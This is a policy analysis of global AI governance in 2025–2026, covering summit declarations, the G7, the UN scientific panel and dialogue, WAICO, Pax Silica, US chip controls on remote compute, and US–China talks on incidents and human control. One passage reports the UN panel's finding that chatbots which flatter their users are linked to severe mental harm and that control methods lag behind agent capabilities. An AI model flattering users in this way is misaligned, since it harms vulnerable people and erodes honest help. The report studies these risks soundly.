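The nineteen countries that signed every summit text accepted a warning of catastrophe in 2023 and a text without one in 2026. Neither signature shows how much they cared about the risk, so the change doesn't show that they stopped worrying. A summit text contains whatever the host could get the others to accept, and hosts have their own interests. TIME described the New Delhi and Paris summits as trade fairs as much as diplomatic meetings. It also reported that China was "all but absent" from New Delhi, where the summit fell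 in the week of Chinese New Year, though China still endorsed the declaration.

The American signature also needs careful interpretation. Kratsios (2026), who headed the US delegation, told the other governments in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Brookings suggests that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new institutions. The change from Paris to New Delhi fits that reading, since the text lost most of what the Americans had reportedly disliked and gained a reference to national sovereignty. But the host also changed, and the United States was promoting its AI exports in New Delhi. Two summits are too few to tell how much each of these factors mattered.

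### The G20, the G7, the UN and Shanghai

The G20 had already taken the development theme further without the United States. At their Johannesburg summit in November 2025, the leaders called for "human-centered" and "development-oriented" AI, and linked it to data governance and digital infrastructure in poorer countries. According to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, the US delegation stayed away, partly because of concerns about the host, and the United States declined to join the declaration. The article warns that the United States could end up following rules that others write. That warning seems premature while the rules are non-binding and most leading developers are American.

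In the summer of 2026 three bodies with very different memberships took up AI within five weeks of each other.

| | G7 summit, Évian | UN Global Dialogue, Geneva | WAICO, Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 15–17 June | 6–7 July | Agreement signed 16 July |
| Mandate | Whatever the leaders choose to discuss | A General Assembly resolution, with one more session due | An agreement among its founding states |
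| Members | Seven countries and the EU; Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea as guests | All 193 UN members, alongside companies, researchers and civil society | 29 first signatories |
| Main priorities | Children's safety online; frontier AI's effect on finance and cybersecurity | Four themes, from opportunities and the AI divide to safety and human rights | Access and capacity-building for developing countries |
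| Notable absentees | China | None by rule; the United States took part at working level | The United States and the rest of the G7 |

France brought the heads of several AI companies to lunch with the G7 leaders at Évian, yet none of the summit's nine documents was specifically about AI. Kirton (2026), in *The G7 Evian Summit’s Strong Performance*, counted 182 commitments, including 35 on critical minerals and 14 on children's online safety. Frontier AI received one paragraph in the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026). In it, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the opportunities and risks further, and the group's cyber experts to share more information.

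The G7 leaders' texts also left out the group's own main AI project, the Hiroshima reporting framework, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Companies use the framework to describe how they assess and reduce risk, and the G7's digital ministers had praised a revised version in May.

Even the seven allies in the G7 agreed on only some priorities. CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) reports that their digital ministers agreed on principles for protecting children, but that the energy impact of AI was a sticking point with the United States. On energy, the final text covers only how much AI consumes. In New Delhi, Kratsios had dismissed climate and equity as "ideological, risk-focused obsessions", whereas Guterres wants every AI data centre to run on renewable energy by 2030.

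Rich countries also worry about access to AI. The week before the Évian summit, President Trump cited national security in telling Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its advanced models. The leaders then discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that might let chosen countries or companies bypass the restriction, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that it was in both sides' interest for Europe to use the best models. European governments have far more computing power than Kenya or Laos, but their access to these models also depends on the US government.

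The UN's work began with the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement that the General Assembly adopted in September 2024. In it, governments committed to creating a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among all member states. The Paris signatories repeated the commitment the following February, and later in 2025 the General Assembly established both in resolution 79/325. The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist.

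The panel presented its first report at the Geneva dialogue. Its central difficulty, as Tanner and colleagues summarise it, is that governments need evidence to act, but once the evidence is clear it may be too late. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. It also reported links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe mental harm. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The lack of recommendations probably makes the report easier for rival governments to accept, but they must still decide which of its many concerns comes first.

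The dialogue's future is less secure than the panel's. The panel has a three-year remit, while the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that a new Secretary-General could not abolish the dialogue but could let it become a lower priority.

WAICO, which began at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, had a narrower purpose from the start. It is meant to help developing countries build, use and govern AI, under principles that include respect for sovereignty, equality and "the diversity of civilizations", according to the Chinese chair's closing statement (Jiemian, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, 2026). Any country may join. The first signatories included Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia,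 and Beijing promised 5,000 training and research places for developing countries over five years (Asia Times, 2026). Those places are easy to count, so outsiders can check whether China keeps at least that part of its offer.

The chair's statement also contains more about danger than the New Delhi declaration. It urges leading companies to develop models "with prudence" and fit them with guardrails, calls for global emergency mechanisms, and insists that AI must remain under human control. A chair's statement doesn't need anyone's signature, so this is China's position and perhaps nobody else's. Even so, the statement and the G7's paragraph on frontier models suggest that concern about frontier risk had begun to return by mid-2026, mostly as concern about cyberattacks and critical infrastructure.

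### The same words in a different order

In a 2019 study of 84 sets of ethics guidelines for AI, Jobin and colleagues found apparent agreement on a few principles. Underneath it, the documents differed widely over what the principles meant and how to apply them. Guey and colleagues, who recount that study, try to measure the differences among the fifteen AI bodies and instruments they compare. They score each one's emphasis on a set of principles as 0, 0.5 or 1, and then calculate:

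orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A text that stresses only rights and safety scores −2, and one that stresses only the other three priorities scores +3. The EU's AI Act scores −2, the Bletchley declaration −1, the Seoul declaration −0.5, the UN dialogue and panel 0, and WAICO +2. On average, the four bodies that admit members by shared values score −1.25, and the four open to any state score about +1.1. But China designed two of the four open bodies, and without them the average for open bodies falls to +0.5 and rests on only two cases.

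The formula also treats the two groups of principles as competing. A document that gave full weight to all five would score +1, the same as one that gave weight only to development. The index therefore measures the balance between the two groups in a text, and a government strongly committed to safety could still appear on the development side. WAICO's score is based on China's 2025 proposal rather than the agreement that states signed a year later.

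The consultations before the Geneva dialogue provide better evidence about how governments rank their priorities. The organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This result is more informative than any summit text because ranking priorities requires a choice that governments can avoid in a declaration. However, it covers only those who chose to make a submission, and it treats governments as one group, so it cannot show whether the United States, China and Kenya agree with each other.

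Governments that prioritise capacity-building may still take the risks seriously. The UN panel found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, which leaves roughly a tenth for everyone else. A minister in a country with no frontier developer has very little influence over how others train their models, but can help train civil servants or connect hospitals. Such a minister might therefore rank capacity-building first even if they accept everything in the panel's report.

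The governments that matter most disagree less about the danger of extreme risks than about who should deal with them. Kratsios warned against policy built on "speculative risks", but in June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. The administration would have little reason to want this access if it saw no danger in the models. It objects to letting an international body decide how to respond.

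Human rights divide governments in a less obvious way. China signed the Paris statement, which aims for AI that is "human rights based", so it can accept the phrase in a non-binding text, but the statement it wrote as host in Shanghai leaves the phrase out. Western governments also say less about human rights than they used to. Kirton counted 15 affirmations of democracy and human rights across all the Évian documents, compared with 81 at the 2024 G7 summit in Italy. The usual view that democracies insist on rights while China resists describes 2024 better than 2026.

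Nearly every government says it wants sovereignty, but they mean different things by it. For Kratsios, a sovereign country owns its AI infrastructure, runs it under its own laws and buys the best components available, which he expects to be American. China emphasises that countries with different political systems should take part as equals, and WAICO sets no test of values for entry. Brookings argues that most countries cannot build everything from chips to models themselves, and recommends that they choose their dependencies carefully and spread them among several suppliers. A developing country could accept parts of all three, buying American chips and sending its engineers to train in Shanghai, but its sovereignty would still depend on neither supplier cutting it off.

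Protecting children is the closest thing to a concrete priority that governments share. All five guest countries at Évian joined the G7 leaders' call for a safer online space for minors, Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety in Geneva, and Kratsios put protecting children first among the aims of an American framework. But the Shanghai statement does not mention children. Success here is also weak evidence that governments can cooperate on other priorities, because no government has to give up its competitive position in AI to protect children from chatbots.

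### Does it help to have so many forums?

The UN panel found more than 40 types of AI governance instrument worldwide, most of them voluntary. Defenders of having so many can argue that work continues when a major country is absent. The other G20 members adopted the Johannesburg declaration without the United States, and China was missing at Seoul but returned in Paris and took part in the UN track. With only one forum, either absence might have stalled everything.

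A conclusion would also be more convincing if several forums reached it independently. Participants at a closed discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought this was happening, partly because the UN panel's report and the *International AI Safety Report* raise many of the same concerns. But the two reports are not fully independent, because Bengio led the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, and both reports rely on the same fairly small body of research.

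Governments so far show little sign of using the choice of forums to find the weakest rule, as critics fear they will. The main reason is that there are few rules to escape. Indonesia agreed to a text at all four summits and then signed the WAICO agreement. Kazakhstan signed it three weeks after joining Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Neither country had to choose, because its commitments did not conflict. Governments can join several initiatives in this way as long as membership requires little of them.

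Texts have become weaker anyway, within single forums. The Paris summit text dropped the thresholds included in Seoul, and the New Delhi text dropped the references to human rights included in Paris. The G7 cut back its wording on energy to keep the support of the United States. Each text needed every signatory's consent, so it could only be as strong as the least willing one allowed. Merging the forums would make that problem worse, because the merged body would have to satisfy every government at once.

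The critics' argument will be stronger once a forum adopts a demanding rule. Suppose one group of countries required developers to report a serious incident within a day, and another allowed them a month. A company could move its testing to the second group, and a government that wanted the investment could switch to that group too. Costa Rica proposed in Geneva that countries agree by 2027 on common terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that work across borders. Chatham House supports the idea because it would spare companies from proving the same thing to several regulators. It would also make lax forums easier to spot, since outsiders could compare rules line by line. Chatham House concedes that no such scheme could bind the United States or China, and expects it to work best among countries outside their rivalry.

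## How does rivalry between the United States and China obstruct agreement?

The United States and China host nearly all frontier AI developers, so a binding rule on frontier AI would achieve little without both countries. Chatham House judges that enforceable agreements are "politically untenable" for either country at present. One reason is that their governments want different things, but rivalry would make an agreement hard to reach even if their goals matched.

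### What the two governments want

In January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, later said at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that the United States had to compete on three fronts of the AI race: building the best technology, securing its supply chains and making American-led systems "the global default". A country pursuing that last aim treats others mainly as customers, which is hard to combine with negotiating rules with them as equals.

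In New Delhi, Kratsios rejected global governance, which fits this policy. As Chatham House points out, Washington can regulate its own companies if it chooses, so it has little incentive to do so by treaty.

China set out its position in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. It supports a new AI institution within the UN framework and an equal right for every country to develop AI. It opposes exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, which in practice means American export controls. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson repeated the objection to exclusive groups almost word for word in November 2026, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

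China calls for guardrails and human control, but a general slowdown would be hard to reconcile with the right to develop that it claims, and would also preserve the American lead. Its support for the UN has required it to give up little so far. A UN body with inspectors would really test that support, and Chatham House thinks China could not accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes.

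### Chips and the security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe. The second state then takes its own precautions, which the first may read as proof of hostility. AI is prone to creating this dilemma because much of it serves both defence and attack. A system that finds flaws in a country's own networks so that engineers can repair them can find the same flaws in a rival's networks, and the rival cannot know which use the owner intends.

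American chip controls are the clearest example. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent computing power from data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, had advised that its rules did not cover selling computing power as a service, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

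BIS moved to close that route on 16 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide companies from China, Macau or other listed countries with computing power above a set limit. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands that frontier developers use.

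The rule also covers chips that suppliers have already delivered. A data centre in Malaysia that starts renting to a Chinese company may need American permission for hardware it has owned for years. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

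Washington sees all this as defence. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American technological lead the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Beijing has reason to see the same rule as an attempt to stop Chinese companies from computing anywhere. Bessent also said that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s, the best chip they can still buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If that industry catches up, Washington will lose both its influence over Chinese developers and the sales records that now help outsiders estimate China's computing power.

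In a security dilemma, both sides mainly want to be safe. If one of them wants dominance for its own sake, its rival's fear is justified and reassurance will not help. Official American statements about winning make it hard for Beijing to tell whether the United States mainly wants safety or dominance.

### Who gains more

A deal that would make both countries richer or safer can also fail because one expects the other to gain more and later use that advantage against it. Political scientists call this a concern for relative gains.

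BIS wrote such a comparison into its chip rules. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, replaced the presumption that BIS would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China with case-by-case review. One condition is that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive. If American purchases of a chip rise from 400,000 to a million, the Chinese limit rises from 200,000 to 500,000. This condition allows China to gain in absolute terms as long as the United States gains at least twice as much.

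A concern for relative gains also makes mutual restraint harder. In the illustrative game used earlier, each state gets 3 if both restrain, while a lone racer gets 5 and the state it leaves behind gets 1. Suppose each state also adds w times its lead over the other to its payoff, or subtracts w times its deficit. A disaster lowers both payoffs by the same amount D, so it doesn't affect the lead. Racing against a restrained rival is then the better choice whenever D is below 8 + 16w, and racing against a racing rival is better whenever D is below 20 + 80w. At w = 0.5 these thresholds are 16 and 60, up from 8 and 20. A disaster of size 12 was enough to make mutual restraint stable when each state cared only about its own result. At w = 0.5, the same disaster leaves racing the better choice whatever the rival does, so the states are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

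Duncan Snidal, a political scientist, showed in 1991 that states' concern about a partner gaining more from cooperation weakens as the number of states grows, because a state that loses ground to one partner may gain it on others. Only two states, the United States and China, lead in frontier AI, so this effect does little to reduce their concern.

### Promises that may not last

Even a fair bargain between the United States and China can fail if neither side can show that it will still honor the deal in five years. This commitment problem arises because a promise made today does not bind the next government or the country that pulls ahead in the AI race.

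Chip policy shows how quickly a government can change course. In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but it was never enforced. The Trump administration loosened restrictions on chip sales to China in January 2026, then in November tightened restrictions on remote access to chips and formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the November rule, and the law firm WilmerHale takes this as a sign of a split within the government. The rule may also be open to challenge in court, because BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently believing that it lacked that authority.

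If American negotiators offered to relax chip controls in return for China limiting its largest training runs, Chinese officials would have to consider whether the offer would survive the next election, or even the next dispute between two American departments. American officials would have the same worry about China, and they would get less warning of a change because Beijing makes more of its policy in private.

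A shift in the balance of power between two countries is harder to guard against than a change of government. The two might agree to share the benefits of AGI while they are equally powerful. If one later gets far enough ahead to dominate the other, it has to give up a great deal to keep its promise, and the other can do little to enforce it. Dividing the agreement into small steps helps, because each side can stop if the other does. This works only while no single step is large enough to give one side a decisive advantage, and some people expect AI progress to include such a step.

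### When openness is dangerous

An agreement that each side could check would need much less trust. Arms control agreements of this kind could also save both sides the cost of arming, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) concludes that states seldom make them because monitoring good enough to catch cheating often exposes other secrets, which the inspecting side could use in a war or an arms race. If no level of access is both informative enough for one side and safe enough for the other, the two sides won't reach a deal.

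Their model makes these two conditions exact. One state can try to arm in secret while the other watches. A successful attempt always comes to light, and an unsuccessful one comes to light with probability τ, which measures the quality of the monitoring. Without inspectors, a deal is possible if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds in one period, k is its cost, and δ is the weight states give to the next period relative to the present. S is what the two sides together save by avoiding conflict. G is how much better off the first state is if it becomes armed than if the other catches and punishes it. The left side is the most the first state can lose by being found out, and the right side is its temptation to cheat.

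In a made-up example, two states dispute something worth 10. A conflict now would give the watching state 6 and the other state 3, and would destroy the remaining 1. If the other state armed first, a conflict would give it 9. S is therefore 1 and G is 6. With δ at 0.9 and both k and λ at 0.1, a deal is possible if the watching state has at least a 43 per cent chance of noticing an unsuccessful attempt to arm. If faster technology raises λ to 0.15, the required chance rises to 75 per cent.

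Spies and satellites may not detect enough, so the second state may have to admit inspectors. What the inspectors learn can improve the watching state's prospects in a conflict. In this example, if the payoff it expects from conflict rises from 6 to more than about 6.5, no division of the 10 will keep both sides in the deal, even with better detection.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996, but he still obstructed inspectors in Iraq because the office that hid the weapons also guarded him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he still had weapons. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly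 switch to making military planes. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how low its arms stocks had fallen.

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of intermediate-range missiles only after American officials found a less revealing method. A sensor at a factory could identify banned missiles as they left, without exposing the design of permitted ones. These cases are fairly good evidence that the trade-off matters, but weaker evidence that it was decisive, because nobody can know whether Saddam would have accepted full inspections if he had felt safe.

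The trade-off between openness and secrecy looks severe for AI. A sensor could detect a banned missile without revealing secrets, but a frontier model's weights are the secret, and an inspector who can read them may be able to copy them. One data centre may also serve a bank, a laboratory and an army, so an inspector looking for a prohibited training run could learn about all three. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines this difficulty for technology with both civilian and military uses. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on that work and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. It gives better odds to an agreement limited to superintelligence, for which an imperfect balance between openness and secrecy might be enough.

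The two countries also differ in how open they are to outsiders. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to find such agreements easier with each other, since outsiders can learn a lot about them without inspectors. American companies publish results and American journalists report on their data centres, so Beijing can already get much of this information. Washington would have to ask China for more access than China needs in return.

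How much exposure a government will accept also depends on how worried it is. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) predicted that states would accept less burden from checks on AI than from checks on nuclear weapons because AI security was a low priority, but said that this could change. The two governments' work on an incident channel suggests that its priority has begun to rise.

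### Pax Silica and the countries in between

Since December 2025, Washington has also been organising its partners through Pax Silica, a supply-chain initiative that began with Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel. Bean writes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that it included 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan after its second summit, in June 2026. The founding Pax Silica Declaration ties members' security to reliable supplies and trustworthy systems. The State Department said at the launch that the initiative aimed to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers who could exploit that reliance, and was not meant to isolate any country.

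Ten of the participants went further on 15 November 2026 and signed the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints, calls for protecting sensitive technology whose theft or transfer would help "hostile actors", and infrastructure such as ports, power and communications. The signatories also resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed five.

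The declaration does not name China. It creates no legal duties and does not govern how developers train or test models. The signatories do not fully agree on what to call the technology. Washington now prefers "super intelligence", which, according to a footnote, means artificial intelligence for some participants.

The first ten signatories did not include the Netherlands or Taiwan, where ASML and TSMC are based. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later.

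Membership does not guarantee Washington's trust. The day after Singapore signed, BIS said that Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and required licences for advanced chips sent to them. American companies operating in these countries are exempt if they meet reporting conditions. A government that joined the American camp for reliable access to chips may doubt that it will get it.

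Some governments have joined initiatives on both sides. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* (October 2026) describes Kazakhstan as the only member of both Pax Silica and WAICO, but Qatar may also belong to both. The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) lists Qatar among the countries that signed WAICO's founding agreement, and The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists it in Pax Silica.

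An editorial in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, compares the two groups to NATO and the Warsaw Pact but explains why the comparison fails. Pax Silica has no binding defence commitment, and within days of signing in San Francisco, Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance. Singapore wants systems that work with both American and Chinese technology. Supplies also flow in both directions. The editorial cites International Energy Agency figures showing that China is the largest refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 per cent.

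This dependence gives each side a way to hurt the other, which might make both more careful. It also gives both a reason to become self-sufficient, after which they would have less to lose from a breakdown. The countries in between have some influence over which of these happens, because both powers want their minerals, markets or data centres, but they cannot make either power open its laboratories.

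### Does the race weaken rules?

Rivalry may also weaken safety regulation within each country. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that governments have come to believe they must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In Abiri's account, each country removes safeguards because it fears the other, which makes both less safe. Abiri thinks the governments' belief is wrong even if national security is their only goal.

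The belief assumes that a faster country can keep its lead, that regulation would slow it down substantially, and that the lead would bring more security than the oversight given up for it. Against the first assumption, Abiri says that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. Against the second, he argues, partly by analogy with environmental standards for cars, that clear rules can encourage investment and innovation. Against the third, he expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, then to spread the means of making biological weapons, and finally to put AGI beyond human control.

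His point about leads is persuasive for published benchmarks but less so for the whole industry, since the United States still has about five times China's share of the largest AI supercomputers. If dangerous capabilities spread within months, a country gains little by racing, but it also gains less from regulating alone, because foreign developers will soon have the same capabilities. The argument therefore supports common rules better than national ones. His claim that investment moves towards regulated markets conflicts with Chatham House's account, in which developing countries put access to technology ahead of strict rules and the EU has softened its approach.

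In the United States, the race with China looks more like an excuse for the lack of AI rules than the cause of it. The country had few binding federal rules on frontier AI to weaken, and even Biden's 2023 executive order imposed minimal constraints on developers, according to Chatham House. Companies have still used the race to argue against regulation. Abiri quotes OpenAI's 2025 warning to the US government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". That year, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation also warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban, but the Senate then removed it by 99 votes to 1.

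The evidence of a real effect is stronger in Europe, though Europeans mainly feared falling behind economically. France and Germany pushed to weaken the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models, citing competitiveness. Chatham House attributes the EU's later retreat to industry pressure, worries about growth, and fear of an American backlash. The British government promised AI regulation, then focused on attracting American investment.

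China is a difficult case for the theory because it has had binding rules on generative AI, covering both content and safety, since August 2023 while competing hard with the United States. However, it softened those rules between the draft and the final version, possibly to help its developers. The November chip rule is also a difficult case for Abiri, because the race led Washington to impose strict requirements on some of the country's most valuable companies and their customers. Rivalry seems to discourage rules that slow a country's own developers but encourage rules that slow its rival's.

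### The case for competing

Some people accept that the race is dangerous and still think their country should try to win it. A country that takes safety seriously can use part of its lead to test its systems and delay a risky release, but without a lead, any delay would put it behind. The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives this argument some support, because in it races are safer when competitors differ widely in ability.

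That argument requires the leader to use its lead to be cautious. Helberg instead wants to use it to make American systems the global default, which rewards speed. The leader must also recognise when to slow down, although there are still no reliable ways to measure and control advanced systems. Beijing may be unable to tell a cautious leader from a reckless one until it is too late to respond, so promising caution does little to reduce the pressure to race.

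A coalition might do better than a single country. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposed that democracies secure the chip supply chain and delay their adversaries' access to it. Once ahead, they could offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. Others propose that the allies build frontier AI together. A group that controls chips could in principle require anyone who wants them to meet safety standards, a power no UN body has.

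Pax Silica has many of the right suppliers, but its declarations set no safety standard. It also includes Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies. Chatham House calls it a "coalition of capabilities", held together by economic exchange. It could still adopt safety rules later, and one proposed working group covers security and resilience. But a coalition that intends to become overwhelmingly strong before it negotiates gives China a reason to hurry.

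Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose deterrence instead in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state about to gain AI dominance would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps with strikes on data centres. States that expect this have little reason to seek dominance. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and believe that something like it already exists. The arrangement is attractive because it requires no treaty or trust between rivals.

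Deterring a rival by threatening to sabotage its AI projects requires a clear trigger. Nobody can say which training run would bring a country close to dominance, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Part of the progress also comes from better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect. A state unsure of its rival's position might strike too early, and the rival might retaliate with conventional or even nuclear weapons. Sabotage may also cause only a short delay if the developers keep copies of their work elsewhere.

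In Coe and Vaynman's model, limited strikes are one of the harmful outcomes when states fail to make a deal. The threat of strikes can also help hold a deal together, because a state that cheats could be struck. Deterrence may therefore be more useful as support for an agreement than as a replacement for one. On its own, deterrence requires each side to find out, without inspectors, how far the other has got.

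## What have the United States and China agreed on AI?

The United States and China have talked about AI on and off since 2023, though each refuses the other's inspectors. By early December 2026 they had agreed to hold a dialogue, to open a line for warning each other of serious incidents, and to keep people in control of the technology, but these agreements do not limit which AI models either country may train.

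### A promise about nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California in November 2023, and their governments announced a channel for consultation on AI. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* warned that without common objectives the dialogue could become "another forum for ritual airing of grievances". At the first session, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, American officials complained about Chinese misuse of AI and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions.

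Both sides called the talks "constructive", Xu and Yang (2024) reported in *Talks open window for cooperation* for the state newspaper China Daily. But Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* found no concrete outcome and compared the session to setting up the table. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judged the results modest. China's press release after high-level talks in August 2024 pointed to a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, but none took place before Biden left office.

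In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents agreed on one point of substance, that decisions to use nuclear weapons must remain in human hands (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Each government included this in its own written summary of the meeting, so it has a firmer basis than anything the two have since agreed about military AI.

However, the promise covers only the decision to launch, not the AI systems that inform it. A president could have ten minutes to respond to an AI system's false report of incoming missiles, order a launch, and still keep the promise. It also required no concession from either leader, since neither wanted to hand the launch decision to a machine.

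### Two accounts of the September summit

China announced a new dialogue after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xi visited Washington in September, and each government published its own account of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts.

| | White House fact sheet, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
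|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agree[d] on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

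*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also claimed the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text doesn't use the term. *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (Al Bayan, 2026) reports that a Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the American wording. The wording is mostly a matter of courtesy while Washington uses "super intelligence" and "AI" interchangeably. It could matter later, because researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An official who wanted to avoid sending an alert could argue that a break-in by an ordinary AI agent was not an "SI incident".

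Neither text specifies which incidents would call for the channel or what each side would tell the other, and Berkowitz points out that nobody had defined either. The leaders also seemed to want different things from it. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes Trump as saying before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", which he said was China's position too. At the White House, Xi spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control.

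On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

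### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and issued no joint text on AI. Accounts of what they agreed differ.

Bessent gave the most specific version of the understanding in a television interview the next day. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first statement would cover even a drone's choice of flight path, while the second might cover only the start of a campaign. VOA reported that the understanding was not in any written statement released after the talks.

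Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would contain or when they would be negotiated, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the regional summit in Shenzhen that week, he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two remarks are compatible if he objects to worldwide rules but would accept a deal between the two countries, though there is too little detail to tell whether that is his position.

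According to the Chinese account, from the state news agency Xinhua and carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The account does not mention military operations or guardrails. China may have accepted more in the meeting than it published, but outsiders can confirm only the general principle, and China could easily deny the rest.

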